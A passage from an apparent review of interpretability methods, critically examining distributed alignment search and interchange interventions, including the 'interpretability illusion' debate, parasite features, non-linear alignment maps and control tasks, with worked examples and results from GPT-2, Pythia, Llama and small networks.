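and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$ again. This time the third coordinate still has its base value. The difference of 4 in the disconnected coordinate has pushed the dormant one from 0 to 2, and the dormant one has changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions is the most effective. If $v$ is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected direction, the swap moves the dormant coordinate by $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$ times the difference in the disconnected coordinate. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half.

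Swapping a larger subspace reveals the problem. If we swap the first two coordinates, the activation becomes $(5,0,1)$ and the output stays at 1. An effect that disappears when the swap covers more of the same activation is therefore a warning sign. Deleting $v$ doesn't reveal the problem, because it turns $(x,0,x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$ and the output becomes zero for every input, which makes $v$ look indispensable.

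### The rowspace test

In a real network, a matrix $W$ often reads the activation. Its nullspace consists of all directions $u$ with $Wu=0$, which have no effect on what comes next. Its rowspace consists of the directions at right angles to all of those. Any direction splits into a part in each, $v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}$. Writing $\Delta$ for the source activation minus the base activation, a swap along $v$ changes the result of the multiplication by

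$$\left(\Delta^\top v_{\text{null}} + \Delta^\top v_{\text{row}}\right) W v_{\text{row}} .$$

The first term in the brackets is suspicious because it takes a difference that would not have affected $W$'s output and turns it into movement that does. Makelov and colleagues test for this by repeating the swap along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone, which removes that term. If most of the effect disappears, they conclude that the swap worked through a dormant pathway.

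Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply this test to the small network in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and find that the good direction fails it. In this network $W$ has a single row, $(0,2,1)$, so the rowspace part of $(0,0,1)$ is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along that part gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would count 80 per cent of the effect of an obviously genuine direction as illusory.

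The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the length of the vector. If $v_{\text{row}}$ has length $c$, the swap scales the difference by $c$ when measuring it and by $c$ again when moving the activation, so the effect is $c^2$ times that of a unit vector. The value of $c^2$ is 0.2 for $(0,0,1)$ and 0.4 for the direction that uses the dormant coordinate.

| Direction | Output after full swap | Rowspace part, original length | Rowspace part, length one |
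|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

When the parts keep their original lengths, the good direction does worse than the bad one, but both pass when the parts are rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does this rescaling and that it makes the supposed illusion larger, but the rescaling actually makes the illusion disappear.

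The small network illustrates the mechanism but can't validate the rowspace test, because neither version of the test can tell the two directions apart. The network's rowspace is a single line, so the two directions' projections onto it differ only in length. Activations vary along that line on ordinary inputs because it includes the third coordinate. In a large network, the rowspace has hundreds of dimensions, and a search can pick one along which activations barely vary on ordinary inputs.

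More generally, Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine direction can have a large nullspace part. Earlier layers produce activations that vary in many directions, and nothing forces those directions to avoid the nullspace of the next matrix. To diagnose a dormant pathway, one also has to show that the direction's rowspace part hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

### Name order in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, using the indirect object identification task. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream at the last token that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find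 the other name and copy it.

Since the signal has only two values, one direction could hold it. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the residual stream after layer 8, where the signal should be, and on the hidden activation of layer 8's MLP, which according to the earlier work plays no significant part in the task. The MLP's output matrix maps that activation's 3,072 coordinates to 768 outputs, so about three quarters of the activation's dimensions lie in the matrix's nullspace.

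They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts and tested on names, objects, places and a sentence template absent from the training prompts. Their main measure is the logit difference, the log odds of the correct name over the other one, which averages 3.3 without any swap. A decrease of 100 per cent would mean no preference between the names on average, and a larger decrease would mean a preference for the wrong name. They also report how often the swap flips the preference, which serves here as the IIA.

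| What they swapped | Decrease in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, they defined the rowspace by the matrices through which the name-copying heads read the signal.

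Swapping activations along the MLP direction closes almost half the gap between the names. But swapping the whole MLP activation, including everything the layer computed from the order of the names, slightly widens the gap. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its nullspace part. As in the small network, activations differ clearly between the two name orders along the nullspace part and much less along the rowspace part. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its nullspace part. Among the heads and MLPs that Makelov and colleagues checked, only the heads known to send the signal had outputs along this direction that differed between the two name orders.

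Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar scores, 70 per cent for the residual stream and 4 per cent for the MLP. They interpret the MLP score as a failure to find any structure, not as an illusion. This is fair as a point about research practice, because DAS studies usually report IIA and nobody would publish a direction that scores 4 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any published result with a high IIA is wrong.

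However, a low IIA doesn't prove a component carries nothing. Makelov and colleagues note that several heads write the signal and several read it, so changing one component will rarely flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. They also ran DAS on each head of layer 8 separately and got an IIA of zero every time, even for the two heads that earlier work had identified as sending the signal. Together, those two heads reached less than 20 per cent. If an IIA of 4 per cent showed that a component carried nothing, the same reasoning would rule out these two heads.

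Their other complaint is that the logit difference can change a lot while behaviour stays the same. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model behaves as before. This happens when a model is almost undecided, but GPT-2 usually isn't on this task. Starting from a logit difference of 3.3, a decrease of 46.7 per cent takes the odds for the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The swap therefore reduces the model's confidence considerably, although it seldom changes the answer.

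### The same effect from random weights

A further experiment makes it hard to believe that the MLP direction reveals anything the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. They trained DAS on its hidden activation. Each swap changed the random MLP's output, and they added that change to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction that reduced the logit difference more than the original MLP direction had.

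A random layer has learned nothing about names, but a swap can still work there. The layer's input contains the name-order signal, and some of that signal survives in the hidden activation. The output matrix can produce almost any change in the residual stream, including the one that the later heads respond to. The success of the swap therefore depends more on the layer's position in the network than on its computation.

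By the same argument, Makelov and colleagues expect dormant pathways in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. To test the first half of the argument, they added a random direction to the residual stream or subtracted it. They then trained a linear classifier on the MLP's hidden activation to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 99.6 per cent of the time when the change was one tenth as long as the activation, and 87 per cent of the time when it was one hundredth as long.

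They recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier signals can't bypass a swap there as they can bypass an MLP. They also recommend checking more than the final effect, for example by finding which components write to the direction.

### Swapping one fact for another

The effect was stronger in a second experiment, on facts. GPT-2 XL, a larger version with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". For 40 pairs of such facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the MLP activation at the last token of the landmark's name, so that swapping along it would make the model give the other fact's answer. The swap often worked, but it failed without the nullspace part, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. The difference between the two landmarks' activations had a cosine similarity of about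 0.9 with the nullspace part and about 0.4 with the rowspace part.

Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism is that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a test can only confirm the algorithm "return the source's answer", and because there are thousands of coordinates to adjust, some direction will almost certainly do that. We can infer little from the experiment about DAS when researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the illusion seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

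A single pair is the relevant case for model editing, though. Some methods change a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every swap along one direction, some edit of this kind gives the MLP the same output at that token. In their tests, the edits changed facts about as often as the swaps did. This may explain an earlier finding that editing a layer can change a fact whether or not the layer stores it.

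### Is a cancelled pathway a pathway?

Wu and colleagues' deepest objection is to the word "illusion". They point out that the small network can also be described in other coordinates. Let $a = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. On ordinary inputs both equal $x/\sqrt2$, and the output is

$$y = \sqrt2\,a - \sqrt2\,b + h_3 = x - x + x .$$

In this description, the network sends $x$ to the output through $a$, cancels it through $b$, and sends it again through $h_3$. Swapping $a$ alone leaves the cancellation incomplete. No set of coordinates is privileged, so Wu and colleagues regard the pathway through $a$ as real and think a good method should be able to find it.

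Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. The conference version stresses that DAS can also find faithful directions.

The remaining disagreement depends on what claim the swap is meant to support. The swap proves that changing $a$ would change the output, but not that the network uses $a$ to produce its ordinary outputs, because $a$ and $b$ together contribute nothing and deleting both would leave every answer unchanged. "Illusion" therefore seems a reasonable word when the swap is used to support a claim about ordinary processing, such as "this layer represents the order of the names and the model uses it."

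### A part with more effect than the whole

In both of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, a single MLP direction had more effect than the whole activation containing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work out when this happens. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, and $\Delta$ the difference between source and base as before. For small changes, swapping along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by

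$$(d^\top w)(d^\top \Delta),$$

and swapping the whole activation changes it by $w^\top\Delta$. The effects of any complete set of directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back.

The best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between those two is $\theta$, its effect is

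$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole activation. The ratio is 1 when they point the same way, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3 at about 78 degrees. At 90 degrees, the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction still does. That last case is the dormant pathway. Less extreme versions of it should be common, since the two vectors will rarely line up exactly.

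DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect in the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation is equivalent to replacing the input. For film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along one DAS direction had three times the effect of swapping the whole activation. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect close to that of swapping the whole activation, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

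They also found it in the residual stream of earlier layers. At most of those sites, DAS had more effect than swapping the whole activation, and at some, swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. This weakens Makelov and colleagues' advice to search in the residual stream. A single position isn't a complete bottleneck, because later attention layers also read the other positions. Even the good direction in GPT-2 Small shows some excess, with a decrease of 140.7 per cent against 123.6 for the whole residual stream at that token. Makelov and colleagues had trained it to maximise the logit difference, an objective with no upper limit.

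Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of any learned swap with the effect of swapping the whole activation. Swapping the whole activation requires no training, but the comparison only measures how much larger the learned swap's effect is. A direction that shows no excess could still be mislabelled.

### Parasite features

The 4 per cent IIA in GPT-2 left open whether a spurious swap can be accurate enough to convince a careful researcher. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that it can, at least when the search is slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. A parasite feature joins two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. Neither has to be disconnected or dormant, and the network may use both for different purposes.

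Their thought experiment starts with a language model that continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". A neuron is added that is $-1$ for masculine subjects and $+1$ for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But replacing the value for "the woman" with the value for "the man" along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the model's direction for verb number pushes the verb towards the plural. This makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

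Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, so it has to read the difference between two activations and change the base along the same direction. An invertible linear map can read along one direction $r$ and write along another, $q$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(r^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\right) q, \qquad r^\top q = 1 .$$

Suppose gender and verb number lie along perpendicular unit vectors $g$ and $n$. Then $r = g$ and $q = g + \lambda n$ satisfy the condition for any $\lambda$. If masculine subjects are at $-1$ and feminine ones at $1$, the swap moves the activation by $2\lambda$ along $n$, and the search can make $\lambda$ as large as needed. With a rotation, an equal mixture of $g$ and $n$ moves the activation by only 1 along $n$.

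Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups are tight enough and far enough apart relative to the distance that the steering requires. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, which require the gap between the groups to be large compared with the ordinary range of activations along the steering direction.

For a swap between two inputs of the same group, the proof shows only that the output stays the same. The unchanged output matches the hypothesised algorithm only if the model's ordinary answer already did. For example, a model that says "The woman is" doesn't follow a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, so checking its ordinary answers would rule out that hypothesis. This check wouldn't rule out a hypothesis that agrees with the model's ordinary answers but misdescribes how the model reaches them.

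Sutter and colleagues rotated the activation, applied a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swapped one of them. For the gender rule in Qwen2-1.5B, their best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for ordinary DAS, which uses only a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods multiplied the odds by roughly 12. So even a rotation alone can give gender considerable control over verb number.

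Their more worrying example is the carry in *MIB*'s addition task, a variable that other researchers had seriously proposed. Ordinary DAS had done poorly on it in Llama-3.1-8B, but the new map found a coordinate in layer 20 whose swap worked reliably. Three further tests suggest that this swap works through a pathway the network does not normally use.

First, they changed the rule by training the search to make the carry change the answer by some number $n$ other than 10. With $n=3$, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 88 instead of 81. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3. Yet for every $n$ from 1 to 9, the swap gave the intended answer at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Since the search succeeds with rules that the model surely doesn't use, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses a carry worth 10.

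They also deleted both coordinates that the linear map had combined. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1. Deleting the whole plane was the right choice, because deleting a single mixed direction could have been misleading, as in the small network. The result suggests that addition hardly needs this plane, although, as they acknowledge, other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for what is missing.

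For the third test, they moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. In the parasitic cases, the two groups of prompts separated along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. The prompts all sat in the middle, where moving an activation had no effect. For ordinary agreement between a subject and its verb, singular and plural prompts sat inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The positions of the prompts are probably a more reliable sign than the diagonals, since the linear map can stretch the plane and change its angles.

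Testing a swap on new words does not rule out this problem. In another experiment, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a swap that made the topic of the sentence, food or entertainment, control the judgement. On nouns and adjectives not used in the search, the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37. The search had found a reliable way to connect topic to sentiment that carried over to new examples, just as a genuine feature would.

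The tests discredit this particular coordinate and the inference from a high IIA to a mechanism, but Llama may still have a carry variable in some other form.

### Activations that no input produces

In the small network, checking whether the new activation looks normal would not distinguish the misleading swap from the good one. The misleading swap gave $(3,2,1)$, which no input produces, because the second coordinate is zero for every input. No input produces the good swap's $(1,0,5)$ either, because the first and third coordinates are always equal.

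Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps usually produce activations outside the network's ordinary range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. Such swaps are guaranteed to stay inside the region only if it is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In language models, they found that swaps with a version of DAS, shifts along a difference of means, and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders all produced activations that differed measurably from ordinary ones.

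The departure is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, as the output ignores the first coordinate in $(1,0,5)$. It is harmful if it activates something that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units, where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$u_1 = [0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_2 = [h_2 - 0.5]_+, \quad u_3 = [h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4]_+ .$$

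The network answers A if the outputs of the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Class A has the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, which give totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which both give 0. The third unit outputs 0 for all four. Adding the difference between the class means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B activations changes both answers to A, so the intervention appears to work perfectly. But for $(0,0,1,0)$, the entire effect comes from the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. For $(0,0,1,1)$, it comes from the first unit, which some class A inputs activate.

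As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations. Here that is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are inactive and the answer returns to B. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the normal range. But this point is the average of the two class A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so a mixture of ordinary activations may not be ordinary itself. The safeguard would also remove the effect in the second case, which used an ordinary unit.

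They also tried to prevent the problem during the search by penalizing the distance between the altered activation and the average of real activations that have the values the swap is supposed to produce. On the price task that earlier researchers had studied in Alpaca, a small penalty made the altered activations more normal without lowering IIA. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced their measure of the distance from real activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions also transferred better to classes the search had not used. They warn that reducing this distance lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it.

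*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for subspaces that are nearly independent of each other, without considering the effect of swaps. If two subspaces vary independently, combining their contents from different inputs should give an activation that could have occurred anyway. In the small network, requiring independence rules out the misleading direction, because $a$ and $b$ always have the same value. It also rules out $(0,0,1)$ for a similar reason. The remaining direction is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, and swapping along it gives $(5,0,5)$, the source's activation.

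Parasite features are harder to catch by measuring how far an altered activation is from normal ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that a steering direction may be active on other inputs, so the altered activation can resemble ones the network often produces. For example, when a swap meant to change gender pushes "the man" into the plural region, the activation may land among those of ordinary plural subjects, and its distance from normal activations would look unremarkable. Training the same search on a rule the model can't be using would still show how little the search's success means.

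## How flexible the search may be before success means nothing

In *Parasite Features*, the search produced stronger spurious effects when a linear map replaced the rotation. A more flexible search could also use nonlinear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task.

An alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that turns an activation into new coordinates. To swap a variable, one applies $\phi$ to the base and source activations, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. In ordinary DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation, but a swap can use any invertible function, and a variable stored along a curve might require a more flexible one.

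### Why a perfect match exists

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the network give it.
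4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability one, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is very large compared with its activations, though this seems rare in practice.

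A task with four inputs shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, and let $h_1$ to $h_4$ be the network's activations for the four inputs. Choose a map whose two coordinates both give the input's number, $\phi(h_i) = (i, i)$, and let the first coordinate stand for the variable. For base $i$, swapping in the first coordinate from source $j$ gives $(j, i)$. If $i$ and $j$ differ, no input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ sends it to. We work out the algorithm's answer for base $i$ when the variable takes its value from source $j$, then pick an unused activation at which the network gives that answer. After we do this for all 12 mixed pairs, every swap has the predicted effect.

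The second assumption lets the map distinguish the inputs, and the third supplies an activation for each answer. The first ensures there is room for everything, because a line has more points than a numbered list can have entries. The fifth covers the four pairs in which the base and the source are the same input. Swapping changes nothing in those pairs, so the network must already give the right answer. For algorithms with several variables, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to record the input.

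A map of this kind is a lookup table, built by running the algorithm on every pair of inputs and recording the answers. The network contributes only the ability to produce each answer. With 1,000 inputs the table has about a million entries, and none of them determines how to map a new input. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting. It proves that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that a search could learn one from limited data.

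### Matching networks that can't do the task

To find out what a search can learn, they compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activation as it is, so the search only chooses which neurons to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, which splits the activation into two halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

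where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting $G(y_1)$ from $y_2$ recovers $x_2$, and subtracting $F(x_2)$ from $y_1$ then recovers $x_1$. The map is therefore invertible however complicated $F$ and $G$ are, and stacking more of these layers makes it more flexible.

The first test used the small network from the first DAS experiments, which compares two pairs of objects. IIA dropped substantially in the third layer with the linear map, but was close to perfect in all three layers with the non-linear map. The most flexible map also reached more than 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights, so the non-linear map's success alone doesn't establish that the trained network's third layer still stores the two comparisons in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

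The search did fail for one algorithm, which stores the first object itself and does all the comparing later. IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every map. When the researchers used only 1,000 training swaps, the non-linear map fitted more than 99 per cent of them. With 1.28 million, it fitted at most 55 per cent, probably because it was too small to hold the lookup table. The trained network also makes such a table hard to build, because it pushes the activations for inputs with the same answer close together. In a large random sample, the closest two inputs with the same answer were 0.085 apart, while their closest two activations in the third layer were only 0.0003 apart. The activations still contained the objects' identities, but in a form very hard to extract.

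Sutter and colleagues tested language models on indirect object identification, using Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The variable was again the order of the two names. They trained each map on a million swaps in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet the non-linear map had perfect IIA on untrained versions of all four. It also matched the algorithm to the two smaller models after full training, although less accurately, perhaps because the activations of small models become too similar late in training.

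The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these successes don't require that, because IIA counts only runs with a swap. In the example with four inputs, 12 of the 16 pairs don't depend on the network's ordinary answers, and with a million sentences almost no pairs would depend on them. The map can therefore supply correct answers that the network never gives by itself. Comparing IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy would reveal these cases.

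The best argument for linear maps comes from training checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model. The model started to learn the task around step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Non-linear maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but admit they can't formalize the intuition. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may do part of the task itself.

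A failed search with a very flexible map is also hard to interpret. In one of five other training runs of the same model, the model learned the task but the non-linear search found no match, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation. Their searches often made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly, so a researcher who stopped early could have concluded that the variable was absent.

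### New sentences and new names

All these scores come from held-out sentences, so the maps generalized to new examples. But in the main experiments, the same names appeared in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still had perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high.

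A random split of the sentences tests the map on new combinations of familiar names. Even in an untrained network, each name has its own fixed vector, so the map can learn to recognise "Juana" and "Kristi" and which activations make the network output each name. It can then handle a new sentence about Juana and Kristi even though the network has no way to find the right name. Splitting by name removes this shortcut. It is the same precaution as keeping all examples of a word on one side of the split when training a probe. A trained model probably passes the name-split test because its later layers copy whichever name the order signal indicates. The map then only has to change the signal, and the copying works for names that the search never used.

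Requiring a search to generalise helps if the test examples differ from the training examples in whatever the map could memorise, but it isn't sufficient. In *Parasite Features*, the spurious swap between a sentence's topic and its sentiment also worked on new words. In the task with two pairs of objects, every object is a fresh random vector, so no test object had appeared in training, yet the non-linear map still reached 80 per cent on an untrained network.

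### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

The theorem concerns algorithms that give the same answers but compute them differently, and Sutter and colleagues tested whether a search can tell two of these apart. Their network receives three pairs of objects. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ say whether the objects in the first, second and third pair are equal. The correct answer is

$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c) \;=\; b \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c).$$

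One algorithm follows the left side and stores "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$". The other follows the right side and stores $b$ and "$a$ or $c$". They always agree on ordinary inputs, but they can disagree after a swap. For example, if only $a$ is true in the base input and only $b$ is true in the source input, both algorithms answer "false" for both inputs. In the second algorithm, moving the value of $b$ from the source to the base makes both stored values true, so the answer becomes "true". In the first algorithm, both stored values are false for both inputs, so no swap between these inputs can change the answer.

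The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first algorithm in known groups of neurons, and another to store those of the second. They then froze the networks and searched each one for both algorithms. A swap with no effect would score about 50 per cent. On the network built for the first algorithm, the linear map scored close to 100 per cent for that algorithm and about 75 for the other. On the network built for the second, it scored close to 100 for that algorithm and about 65 for the other. The non-linear map fitted both algorithms almost perfectly on both networks.

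This is unusually direct evidence for limiting the map, because the correct algorithm is known. It also shows that an algorithm the network doesn't use can reach an IIA of 75 per cent, well above chance. But the training had placed each variable in its own neurons, the arrangement that a linear map is best at finding. If a network stored its variables in a curved form, the same restriction could make the search miss the correct algorithm.

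### Arbitrary outputs as a control

Even a single direction leaves DAS a lot of freedom, as the MLP with random weights showed. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) measured how much of DAS's success comes from that freedom by borrowing control tasks from probing. Each method has to produce an arbitrary relation between inputs and outputs as well as perform the real task. We have no reason to expect the network to contain a mechanism for the arbitrary relation, so success on it measures what the method can impose.

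The benchmark has 29 tasks about English grammar. Each example is a pair of sentence openings that differ in one feature, such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Arora and colleagues fitted one direction at a time on 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap changes the odds in favour of the source's word, so a score of 3 means a factor of about 20. They took the score at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged over layers. Choosing the best position could inflate the scores a little, but random directions never scored above 0.05 under the same rule.

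The table gives results for five Pythia models, before and after adjusting for the arbitrary task.

| Model size | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted | Difference of means, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
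| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Before the adjustment, DAS has by far the largest effects, and Arora and colleagues call it the most effective method. The adjustment removes three quarters of DAS's score in the largest model. The linear probe and the difference of means lose almost nothing, which makes sense because neither method uses the network's output to choose a direction. After the adjustment, the probe scores higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters, and the difference of means does so in every model with at least 1.4 billion.

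For models above 70 million parameters, Arora and colleagues report the better of two probes with different training settings. This gives the probe an advantage starting at exactly the point where it overtakes DAS. But a choice between two settings probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 1.3 in the largest model, and it can't explain why the difference of means also overtakes DAS.

A low adjusted score shows that DAS, like a large probe, could have produced much of the effect without a mechanism to find. It doesn't show that DAS found the wrong direction on the real task. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare raw effects between a method that optimises the output and one that doesn't.

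*CausalGym* also tests the difference of means corrected for the covariance. In the largest model, the corrected difference had a raw score of only 0.27, compared with 2.91 for the uncorrected one. Part of the gap may be noise, because the covariance of a large model's activations is hard to estimate from 400 examples. But the result fits Marks and Tegmark's practice of using the correction to classify but not to intervene.

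### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Controls and restrictions reduce the number of meaningless matches, but several matches may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the matches in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could compute "at least one input is true" and "not both are true", or it could compute "only the first is true" and "only the second is true".

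Researchers took two candidate algorithms and tried every assignment of each algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm. They also started from the network instead, looking for parts that compute XOR by themselves, and then worked out what each neuron in those parts could represent. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

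These results did not require a flexible map, because the variables were in individual neurons, with no rotation. Restricting the search to linear maps would therefore still have left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

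XOR is an extreme case, however, because its two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so tests on it can't rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added functions, up to four. A language task with thousands of varied inputs should rule out many more. But larger networks also offer more candidates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 parts that gave the same answers as the whole.

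The counts also include some explanations that needn't conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network may compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, in which case both locations are correct. Two different algorithms conflict more seriously, because they predict different results for some swaps of their own variables. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would identify the correct one, since a correct explanation might involve one more neuron than an incorrect one.

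### When different descriptions can all be true

Some explanations differ only in notation. If two DAS runs return different sets of directions that span the same subspace, every swap has the same effect in both. Replacing the matrix $V$ with $VQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation within the subspace, leaves the projection unchanged because $VQQ^\top V^\top = VV^\top$.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with a correct abstraction in which each concept has its own block, or group of coordinates. They find that the changes of coordinates that preserve every abstraction built on those blocks are those that make any invertible change within each block, linear or not, and then reorder the coordinates.

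Mixing two blocks can destroy the correspondence. Suppose two coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 and each represent one concept. Replace the first with $y_1$, which is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and keep $y_2 = x_2$. The new coordinates contain the same information, but recovering the first concept now requires both. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, which is no longer a swap of one coordinate. The maps in the proof by Sutter and colleagues mix information far more drastically, since each coordinate identifies the entire input.

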